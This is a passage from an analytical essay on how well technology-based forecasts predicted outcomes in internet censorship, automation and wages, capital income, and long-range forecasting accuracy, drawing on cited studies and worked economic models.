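- **Law** would not reach people who wrote or read online.
- **Users** would look for whatever the censors were hiding.

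The premise about firms proved false early. Most people reach the network through one of a few access companies and write on one of a few platforms, even though a message may have many routes. These companies need licences, and their staff can go to prison. China holds them responsible for what customers post, so they employ their own censors. Foreign traffic also enters the country through a small number of gateways, where the state can filter it.

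Governments could also use the law against people who wrote online. In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo gave the authorities information about his email account. But law could protect speech as well. Barlow wrote his declaration in anger at an American statute against indecent material online. In 1997 the Supreme Court removed that threat by striking down the statute's main provisions, and the network's design had little to do with the outcome.

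### What Chinese censors removed

In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts showed that Chinese censors were removing only some posts. This was easier than stopping everything, which Clinton had assumed a censor would try and fail to do. The researchers' system downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites soon after users wrote them, and later checked which had disappeared. In the first half of 2011, censors removed about 13 per cent of the posts on the topics the team studied.

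Censors were not much more likely to delete criticism of the government, even harsh criticism, than praise. They concentrated on posts about events that might bring people together outside the state's control, whichever side the writer took. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, for example, a false rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation sent crowds to the shops in one province. Posts about the rush had little to do with politics, but censors deleted them at a high rate. In a later experiment, the same researchers wrote their own posts on about 100 sites and got similar results.

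King and his colleagues suggest that the government tolerated complaints partly because they revealed which local officials were unpopular. The internet let far more Chinese people criticise their rulers in public, as Barlow would have predicted, but their posts also gave the rulers information that helped them stay in power. The results describe 2011 and may understate how strictly the government has controlled criticism since. In 2013 China's highest court ruled that a defamatory post could lead to prison if 500 people shared it.

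### Beijing students with an open internet

The premise about users remained plausible for longer. Chen and Yang (2019) tested it in *The Impact of Media Censorship* by giving university students in Beijing free software that bypassed censorship for 18 months. A control group received nothing. Some of the students with the software were also encouraged for four months to visit blocked foreign news sites. The experiment ran from 2015 to 2017 and, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, included 1,400 students.

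Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive news, and nearly half never used the software. Those who received encouragement, however, kept reading foreign news after the encouragement ended. The American Economic Association reports that they became more pessimistic about China's economy and more sceptical of the government, and that more of them planned to leave the country. Lantern, a digest of research on censorship, estimates that the median student in this group moved from the 47th to the 56th percentile across all the outcomes measured.

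Barlow was therefore partly right about users. Uncensored news did change minds, but most students didn't look for it, perhaps because they had never learned what they were missing. They also passed little of it on. In a simple model that Chen and Yang built from these findings, China's censorship could survive even if many citizens gained open access.

Students in Beijing are better educated than most Chinese people, and probably more interested in the world outside, so ordinary users might have been less curious still. But nothing dramatic happened in China during those 18 months, and far more people might have wanted foreign news in a crisis. The researchers also measured intentions more easily than actions. Students who leave the country put no pressure on its government.

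### Mobile internet and trust in government

Most other studies cover a single country, which makes it hard to separate the technology's effect from that of local institutions. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) compares 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017, using surveys of 840,537 people to see how opinion changed when 3G arrived. 3G was the first type of mobile network on which people could easily browse the web and watch video.

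In an average region, 39 per cent of the population gained 3G coverage over the decade. Guriev and colleagues estimate that this reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 per cent, and raised the share of people who thought it corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77 per cent.

Companies do not choose at random where to put up masts, so the researchers ran several checks. Opinion did not shift before 3G arrived, and trust in the local police, whom people can judge without a phone, did not change afterwards. The researchers also used lightning, which damages equipment and delays new networks, especially in poorer countries. Government approval held up better in regions with frequent lightning. In poorer countries, the lightning method gave an effect about two and a half times as large as the ordinary comparison did, so the direction of the effect is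 more certain than its size.

The average conceals large differences between regimes:

| Setting | Effect of 3G on approval of the government |
|---|---|
| Uncensored internet | Approval falls |
| Uncensored internet, but censored press and television | Approval falls further |
| Censored internet | No measurable change |
| Least corrupt governments, such as Denmark's and Switzerland's | Approval rises |

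Guriev and colleagues attribute this pattern to what people learn about their government. News lowers a government's standing if the truth is worse than voters had thought and raises it if the truth is better. The result for censored countries is the least reliable, because people under a dictatorship may hide their opinions from an interviewer. Governments also choose whether to censor, which could bias the comparison, but the researchers calculate that the most likely bias would make censorship look less effective than it is.

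Lower trust in government did not always help democracy. Across 102 elections in 33 European democracies, the spread of 3G reduced incumbent parties' vote share by an estimated 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Exposure of real corruption can't fully explain this, since every opposition party could have benefited from it. Another study found that the social network VK increased both protests and support for the regime in Russia.

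### Where the effects held and where they reversed

Governments have become better at controlling the internet since Barlow wrote. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political rights, reported in *Freedom on the Net 2025* that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the fifteenth year in a row. Conditions worsened in 28 of the 72 countries it assessed and improved in 17, and China and Myanmar had the lowest scores. The scores are based on experts' judgements. They also measure how hard governments try to control the internet, and a government may try harder because it feels threatened.

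Government control of the internet can still backfire. In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and YouTube. Young people already angry about corruption protested in the streets, police killed at least 19 of them on the first day, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Four months later, Iran's government cut off almost all internet access during nationwide protests and put them down with great violence. Protesters in both countries had organised on their phones. To predict the different outcomes, a forecaster would have needed to know whether the security forces would keep shooting.

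Some effects of the internet held under every kind of regime. Guriev and colleagues found that 3G increased internet use in censored and uncensored countries alike. But its effect on approval of the government depended on censorship and corruption, and reversed where governments were least corrupt. The technology largely determined whether more people went online, but it had less influence on whether they lost faith in their rulers, and still less on whether those rulers fell. Barlow was right about how fast the network would spread, but he treated that as if it settled who would control it.

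## Jobs and wages: automation from telephone exchanges to AI

Forecasts about work often rest on an even shorter deduction than Barlow's, that if a machine can do a task, the workers who do it will lose their jobs. But even if employers adopt the machine, the workers may keep their jobs if lower prices lead customers to buy so much more that the firm still needs as many people. A forecast of general unemployment is right only if the displaced workers also fail to find other jobs.

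### Telephone operators

In 1920 telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging cords into a switchboard, until rotary dials and mechanical switches let callers make the connections themselves. AT&T, which ran most of the network, changed over one city at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, and Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, got them in 1939.

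*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses these differences in timing to measure how automation affected young women's employment. It dates the switch in 261 cities of up to 100,000 people from company records and newspapers, and compares them with almost 2,600 others that had not switched by 1940. The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent as soon as a city switched. Young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T mostly hired, immediately lost nearly 2 per cent of all their jobs.

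Existing operators did badly. Feigenbaum and Gross matched census records to family trees that genealogists had posted online, so that they could follow women who had changed their names on marriage. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than expected from the comparison with other cities. Operators of any age who still had a job were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

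Young women who came of age after telephone exchanges were automated were just as likely to work as those before them. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share working in restaurants rose by 0.8. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before.

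The evidence for this recovery is good but not conclusive. The estimated effect on young women's employment rate is close to zero, give or take about 0.8 percentage points. The direct loss of operator jobs was only 0.66 points on the same measure, so the employment rate alone can't quite rule out that nothing replaced them. The growth in similar occupations is more persuasive. Wage data exist only for the end of the period and are too imprecise to rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch.

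Adoption was also slow. Inventors had a working mechanical switch in the early 1890s, but AT&T began recommending the technology only in 1917 and converted its last exchange in 1978. In a companion paper, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that operators were involved in nearly everything the company did, so it had to reorganise the business around the machines, and even then they were profitable only in larger markets. A forecaster in 1895 who deduced that the operator's job would end would have been right about what the machines could do, but wrong by decades about when they would be adopted. A further prediction of lasting unemployment among young women would have failed because there was demand for their work elsewhere.

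### Bank tellers

The economist James Bessen popularised the cash machine as an example of automation that did not destroy an occupation. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), he reports that the average urban branch in the United States needed 20 workers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Because branches had become cheaper to run, banks opened more, and the number in urban areas rose by 43 per cent. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services.

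On these figures, the new branches replaced most but not all of the lost jobs, since 0.65 × 1.43 is about 0.93. Nationally, the number of tellers still rose, from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Total American employment grew by roughly 40 per cent over the same period, so tellers became a smaller part of the workforce. States and then Congress also helped by relaxing the laws that had restricted where banks could open branches. Cash machines would probably have eliminated more jobs under the old rules.

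The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 600,000 tellers in 2008 but only about 350,000 by 2023. Customers had begun to bank online and by phone, which gave them less reason to visit a branch. The original deduction had failed because of demand for branches, and that demand later fell. People who cited tellers around 2010 as proof that automation is harmless had judged too early, just as 1970 would have been too early to judge Keynes's prediction of a fifteen-hour week.

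### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

American hospitals did the opposite. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* (2025) that radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025 and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, about 48 per cent more than in 2015, or roughly a tenth more after inflation. According to the *New York Times*, the Mayo Clinic had 55 per cent more radiologists in 2025 than when Hinton spoke.

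Hinton was wrong partly because he overestimated what the systems could do. Many early systems looked for a single condition and did worse on scans from hospitals they had not been trained on. But radiologists spend much of their time on other work, such as advising doctors and talking to patients, so even a system that read scans perfectly would not do the whole job. Regulators and insurers were more cautious about software that works alone than about software that helps a doctor. Demand for scans also grew, because an ageing population needed more of them and faster reading made them easier to order.

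Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, and that he had been wrong about timing but not direction. He may turn out to be right, because AI has improved greatly since 2016 and the other obstacles are partly legal, and governments can change laws. But his advice was about training, which depends on timing. A doctor who started training in radiology in 2016 would have finished in the early 2020s, during a shortage of radiologists.

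### Young workers and AI in 2026

AI can now do parts of many jobs besides radiology. The most detailed American evidence on its effects comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which studied the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. It found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at the firms in the sample rose by about 6 per cent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

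Workers aged 22 to 25 fared much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Their employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier. Firms mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing more of them or cutting their basic pay. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, not to help with them.

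Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Exposed and unexposed occupations were also diverging in some ways before ChatGPT. Remote work may also contribute by giving employers less reason to hire young people, as Dobson (2026) reports in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?* The gap persists after the Stanford team allows for remote work and leaves out technology firms. This makes it less likely that either remote work or something particular to technology firms explains the whole gap, but there could be other causes.

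This is nearly the reverse of what happened to telephone operators. Dial telephones hurt experienced workers most, and beginners found other jobs. With AI, experienced workers in exposed occupations have so far kept their jobs. Young Americans have found some work elsewhere, but their total employment in the sample was still about 2 per cent below its 2022 level, while employment in every older group had grown.

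French researchers found a similar pattern in hiring. By March 2026, hires of 21- to 29-year-olds on permanent contracts had fallen by 28 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23 per cent and 6 per cent respectively. Young people were finding it harder to get permanent jobs, but those who already had them were staying in them. The underlying study, the Banque de France's *Generative AI*, found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

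In Swedish data up to June 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 6.5 per cent relative to less exposed occupations at the same employer. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that researchers there blamed a weaker economy for most of the overall fall in job advertisements. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline. Head Topics (2026) adds that hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

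The studies measure different things, so the differences between their results may not be due to institutions, such as France's stricter rules on dismissal. The American figure of 19 per cent is a gap in the number of people employed, while the French figure of 28 per cent is a fall in the number hired over a period. If departures fall as much as hires, the number employed doesn't change. The studies also cover different ages, dates and kinds of contract, and classify exposure differently. To learn whether law changes AI's effect, researchers would need to apply one method to several countries and allow for the state of each economy.

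The studies show that a general slump in youth hiring isn't enough to establish that AI is the cause, because Canada had one in jobs with little exposure to AI. They are also evidence against the simple deduction as applied to AI. Genre and Parpais report that about two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026, yet none of these studies found a collapse in total employment. Firms in the same survey, however, expected a moderately negative effect on jobs over the next three years.

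### When machines can do every task

Telephone operators could become typists because typing still needed a person. The case for mass displacement is much stronger if machines can do every job more cheaply than people, as Barnett and colleagues expect, because any new task that people invent would go to machines too.

What happens to pay then depends on how easily capital can replace labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of capital leads firms to use 2 per cent more capital per worker. A standard model, the constant-elasticity production function, gives output Y from capital K and labour L. With equal weights on the two,

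Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If competition makes employers pay workers what an extra hour of work adds to output, labour's share of income is

1 / (1 + (K/L)^ρ)

Suppose there are 100 units of capital for each unit of labour. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and labour's share of income is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent. Machines can largely stand in for people, so labour's scarcity does not earn it a large share. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and labour's share is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99 per cent, because machines are of little use without people to work with them and people are scarce.

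A small share is not the same as a low wage, however. When capital and labour are equal, output per worker in this model is 1 and the wage is 0.5, whatever σ is. The table shows what happens when capital grows a hundredfold:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output per worker | Labour's share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 99% | 1.96 |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 2 | 30.25 | 9% | 2.75 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 1% | 0.5 |

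Workers earn more when σ is 2 and they receive 9 per cent of income than when σ is 0.5 and they receive 99 per cent, because the economy is so much larger. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, the wage doesn't rise, because a worker is worth only as much as a machine that could do the same work, however many machines there are. Labour's share then shrinks towards zero as capital accumulates. Most estimates for past economies put σ below 1, although Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) estimated about 1.25. These estimates come from economies whose machines needed operators, so they are a weak guide to the effects of machines that work on their own.

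In this model, more capital never lowers wages. To see how wages could fall, economists have to let machines take over new tasks, as Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh do in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). By AGI (artificial general intelligence), the paper means AI that can perform every task people can. It describes a race between automation, which crowds workers into fewer tasks, and capital accumulation, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

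To see the race in a simplified version, suppose customers always divide their spending equally among all tasks, machines can do a share β of those tasks, and there are k units of capital per worker. On any task machines can do, one unit of capital does as much as one worker. The wage is then the larger of 1 and (k(1 − β)/β)^β. The minimum of 1 is what a unit of capital earns once machines can do everything.

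| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker if k = 100 | Wage if k = 100 | Wage if k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 32 |
| 75% | 55 | 14 | 78 |
| 90% | 87 | 8.7 | 69 |
| 99% | 101 | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| 100% | 101 | 1 | 1 |

With 100 units of capital per worker, automation first raises wages and then lowers them by more than 90 per cent, while output never falls. Faster capital accumulation delays the decline but doesn't prevent it if machines eventually do everything. Rising wages, like those in the early rows of the table, therefore don't prove that wages will keep rising.

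Korinek and Suh also describe a future in which wages rise forever. This requires an endless supply of ever more complex tasks, enough of which machines can never do. If human abilities have a limit that machines can pass, wages collapse. They also find that wages may fall further if a fixed resource, such as land, limits growth.

Pascual Restrepo is less gloomy about the level of wages in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it could do without. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, but their pay approaches the value of the computing power needed to replace them. That could be a good wage if replacing a person takes a lot of valuable computing, but if it takes very little, the wage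 could be near the subsistence level that Hanson deduced for brain emulations. In either case labour's share of income tends to zero, because computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't.

### Who receives the income from capital

Suppose labour's share does fall to 9 per cent, and the other 91 per cent goes to the owners of capital. In the example with σ = 2, output per worker is 30.25, of which 2.75 is wages and 27.5 is income from capital. With the same machines, incomes in a society of 100 such workers depend on who owns the capital and how it is taxed. If everyone owns an equal share, each has an income of 30.25. If one person owns all of it, the other 99 have 2.75 each. If the government then taxes income from capital at 40 per cent and divides the money equally among all 100, those 99 have 13.75 each, assuming that the tax doesn't reduce the amount of capital.

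To predict how most households would live, a forecaster therefore needs premises about ownership, taxes and transfers. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel supply some in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They think Piketty was probably wrong about the past, because capital needed workers, and accumulating more of it raised wages and reduced its own return. Once machines can replace labour completely, they argue, accumulation will no longer have these effects, and inequality will grow without limit unless governments redistribute. Rich people save a larger share of their income and often get better returns, partly because small investors can't easily buy shares in private AI companies. Poor countries would also lose their usual route to growth, which is to attract investment with cheap labour.

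Differences in saving can have large effects. Suppose capital earns 8 per cent a year, and rich families reinvest three-quarters of that while other families reinvest a quarter. Rich families' wealth then grows by 6 per cent a year and other families' by 2 per cent, so the ratio between them rises nearly sevenfold in fifty years. At present, someone with no inheritance can catch up a little by saving from wages, but they would have nothing to save if wages became negligible.

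Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steeply progressive tax on capital would stop this, and that countries would have to coordinate it because capital can move abroad. A critic can accept their model and still doubt the forecast. Fortunes get divided among heirs, spent or given away, and if rich and poor families reinvested at the same rate, the ratio of their wealth would not change. People might also keep paying extra for human carers, performers or priests, so workers would still earn some income. The tax would also reduce saving, which would slow growth while capital is still scarce. Each of these replies concerns habits or policies that Trammell and Patel have to assume, though none shows that inequality would stay moderate.

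The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the essay's deeper premise that humans will still control the machines and that courts will still enforce property rights for people who contribute nothing to production. He thinks neither is likely once AI far exceeds human abilities. If he is right, governments may never have to decide how to tax capital, because its human owners could lose it too.

Oil is a rough precedent for income that requires little local labour. Norway taxes oil companies heavily and puts the proceeds into a public fund, now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Alaska's own fund pays each resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. Equatorial Guinea used much the same drilling technology, but its ruling family grew very rich while most of the population stayed poor. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, so its citizens could insist on a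 share.

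## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

A writer with a different thesis could have picked two countries other than Norway and Equatorial Guinea, and forecasts chosen as examples have the same weakness. Bloch's forecast about trenches and Hinton's about radiologists are easy to remember, but they don't show how often forecasters are right. To measure that, researchers have to collect many forecasts, decide what counts as success, and score them all, including the dull ones.

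### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed past long-range forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and concluded that he could learn little from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 can't be checked because it doesn't define "reliable". A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is precise enough to check, and the actual level was about 370.

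Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes it hard to tell whether they were overconfident. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed to be 50 per cent sure, but a poor one for someone who claimed to be 90 per cent sure. A high score may only mean that the questions were easy, unless it is compared with a baseline such as a simple extension of past trends.

People also remember old forecasts selectively. In 1900 the engineer John Watkins published 28 predictions about the next century, which Hanson cites as a success. Watkins foresaw cameras that could send pictures across the world, but he also expected the letters C, X and Q to disappear from English. Slate Star Codex judged only eight of the 28 predictions even somewhat correct.

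People who score a vague forecast after the event can read it generously or harshly. The futurist Andy Hines reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent of his own predictions were exactly right. Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent. Kurzweil and Luu may not have scored the same predictions, but so wide a gap suggests that the result depends heavily on who does the scoring.

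### Lists of predicted inventions

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). Forecasts with an average rating of 2 or lower counted as accurate, and about 45 per cent met that standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Hines rated the same list himself and judged 49 per cent accurate.

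Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the claims. If they meant that this many would come true, as Muehlhauser thinks, they were far too confident.

Accuracy varied widely between fields. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, while none of the other eight fields did better than about half. The forecasts the panel rated highest included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. It gave its lowest ratings to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright's explanation is that computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

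Extending a trend works only if the trend lasts. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay points out that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected far more change in materials, transport and medicines than came, and too little only in electronics. A forecaster in 1967 had to choose which trend to extend without the hindsight that makes the choice easy now.

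A larger project for the US Defense Department looked at how well forecasts predicted timing. Carie Mullins, who wrote its 2012 report, found that a forecast's method and time horizon mattered more than most of its other attributes, and that quantitative trends predicted dates better than opinion did, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Hanson says a related paper by members of the same team covered about a thousand forecasts.

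In a 2013 journal article, Mullins and three colleagues counted a forecast as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30 per cent of the number of years it looked ahead. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 had to come true between 2004 and 2016. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that, by this rule, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those for eleven years or more.

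It isn't clear whether 14 per cent is better than guessing. The article concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses, while the paper Hanson cites found forecasts significantly better than random even 10 to 25 years ahead. The answer depends on what counts as a random guess about a date, and Muehlhauser finds the article's version unconvincing.

Kott and Perconti found far greater accuracy in their own study. They took 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the technology of ground warfare in 2020, made by five authors, one of them a novelist. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A forecast earned full marks if any country had built and fully tested the system, offered it for sale or put it into even experimental use. The forecasts averaged 0.76 overall, with 0.87 for those about information technologies, such as sensors and cyber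 warfare, and 0.65 for those about physical ones, such as guns and vehicles.

The studies used different rules, which explains much of the gap between 0.76 and 14 per cent. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct even if the weapon arrived ten years earlier than predicted. Mullins could count the same forecast as wrong, and the events in her team's collection tended to happen a few years earlier than forecast. Kott and Perconti also dropped vague statements and did not count important technologies that their five authors had failed to foresee. The low score for physical technologies is partly due to contradictory forecasts, such as one author's prediction that there would be electromagnetic guns on aircraft and another's that there would be none.

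### Devices and their effects

Kott and Perconti deliberately left out adoption and politics to judge technical progress separately. Their high score therefore measures only how well forecasts predicted what could be built. Kahn and Wiener's list also consists mostly of devices and techniques. Albright's panel scored the list's "lifestyle" forecasts poorly, but it scored materials and aerospace poorly too, so the results don't show whether social effects are harder to predict. Technical feasibility doesn't guarantee adoption. Kay gives the example of automated grocery stores, which were feasible by 1998 but which people didn't want.

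The most direct comparison between predictions of future technologies and predictions of their effects is George Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), which checked predictions made by Americans. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technological change. General technical expertise improved accuracy weakly at best, and expertise in the particular field didn't improve it.

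Pool's study of the telephone supports the same conclusion, as does Elon University's *How experts expected 2020 to look 10-15 years ago* (2020), which looked back at forecasts about the internet. Many were accurate, but experts who offered updated views said that people had vastly underrated the internet's effects on intelligence and emotions.

Forecasts of devices have probably been more accurate than forecasts of social effects, but the evidence is thin. Wise's predictions are old and all American, and a social effect is harder to define than a machine, which gives a judge more room to mark a social prediction wrong. None of these reviews reports a separate score for forecasts deduced from a technology's characteristics, so they can't show whether deduction does worse than other ways of predicting society or whether society is hard to predict by any method.

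### Twenty-five-year forecasts of bombs and borders

Scoring is fairer when forecasters give probabilities. The usual measure is the Brier score. If f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(f − x)²

A perfect Brier score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose a forecaster gives a country a 20 per cent chance of testing a nuclear bomb within 25 years. If the country tests one, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and if it doesn't, the score is 0.2² = 0.04. When the true chance is 20 per cent, this forecast scores 0.16 on average. A forecast of zero would average 0.20 and a forecast of 50 per cent would average 0.25, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they actually believe.

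The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes in national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, published the scores once the last forecasts had come due:

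| Topic and horizon | Always say "no change" | Always give the true average rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
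| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The "true average rate" is a hard baseline to beat because it uses the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Both groups still beat it at 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, specialists on nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the cases that came true and 9 per cent to those that didn't. Specialists on borders gave 37 and 14 per cent, and did no better than the non-specialists.

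These forecasts suggest that some intermediate outcomes are predictable a generation ahead. But the evidence comes from only 15 nuclear specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status, with India having already exploded a device in 1974. Tetlock also chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance.

One of the successful specialists wrote in 1997 that "many states can build the bomb but powerful forces deter them", and singled out South Asia and North Korea as the places where those forces were too weak. The specialists did not deduce the bomb's spread from its power. Tetlock and colleagues think asking a few questions might reproduce such forecasts. One, mainly about technology, is whether the country has a weapons programme. The others are whether it fears for its survival, and whether an alliance could reassure it or sanctions or aid could change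 its mind.

A good score can also be luck. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would be used in war within ten years, and the others gave 13 per cent. None were used, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if any had been used, and one outcome isn't enough to show which group had judged the risk correctly.

### Forecasts that were too slow about AI

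Forecasters who rely on how often things happened in the past can also be too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group that Tetlock helped to found, asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subject, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of 172 questions. On AI, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened:

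| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 per cent chance would have a Brier score of 0.95, and one who gave it 8.6 per cent would have 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Someone who reasoned from growing computing power and improving models would probably also have done better than the two forecasters, which favours the deductive side.

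The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as they did. These machines already worked, so being able to build a technology was a poor guide to its cost and scale.

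Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue", partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat assuming the current trend would continue.

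*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, reports that the median expert forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put general AI in the 2030s. Nobody can check the accuracy of these forecasts yet, but when forecasters keep revising in one direction, they have probably been too slow to respond to the evidence.

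Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which asks experts, superforecasters and the public every month about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. In August and September 2025, for example, its *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve, or greatly help solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's revisions to forecasts from summer 2025, so the institute can now track how forecasts change as well as their errors.

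Far fewer forecasts of AI's effects on society can be scored yet. The AI results from the 2022 contest cover what machines can do, while its questions about the share of adults in the labour force and the size of the software industry will not be resolved until 2030. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about human extinction, so the record so far does not show whose views of the distant future to trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views.

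### How to make a conditional forecast

Deduction, trends and judgement do well on different questions, so a forecaster has good reason to combine them. Gruetzemacher (2020), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, proposes using expert judgement, statistics and scenarios together for AI that could transform society. No such combination has a long record yet, but the studies above suggest a procedure:

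1. Use the technology's characteristics to work out the feasible range of outcomes.
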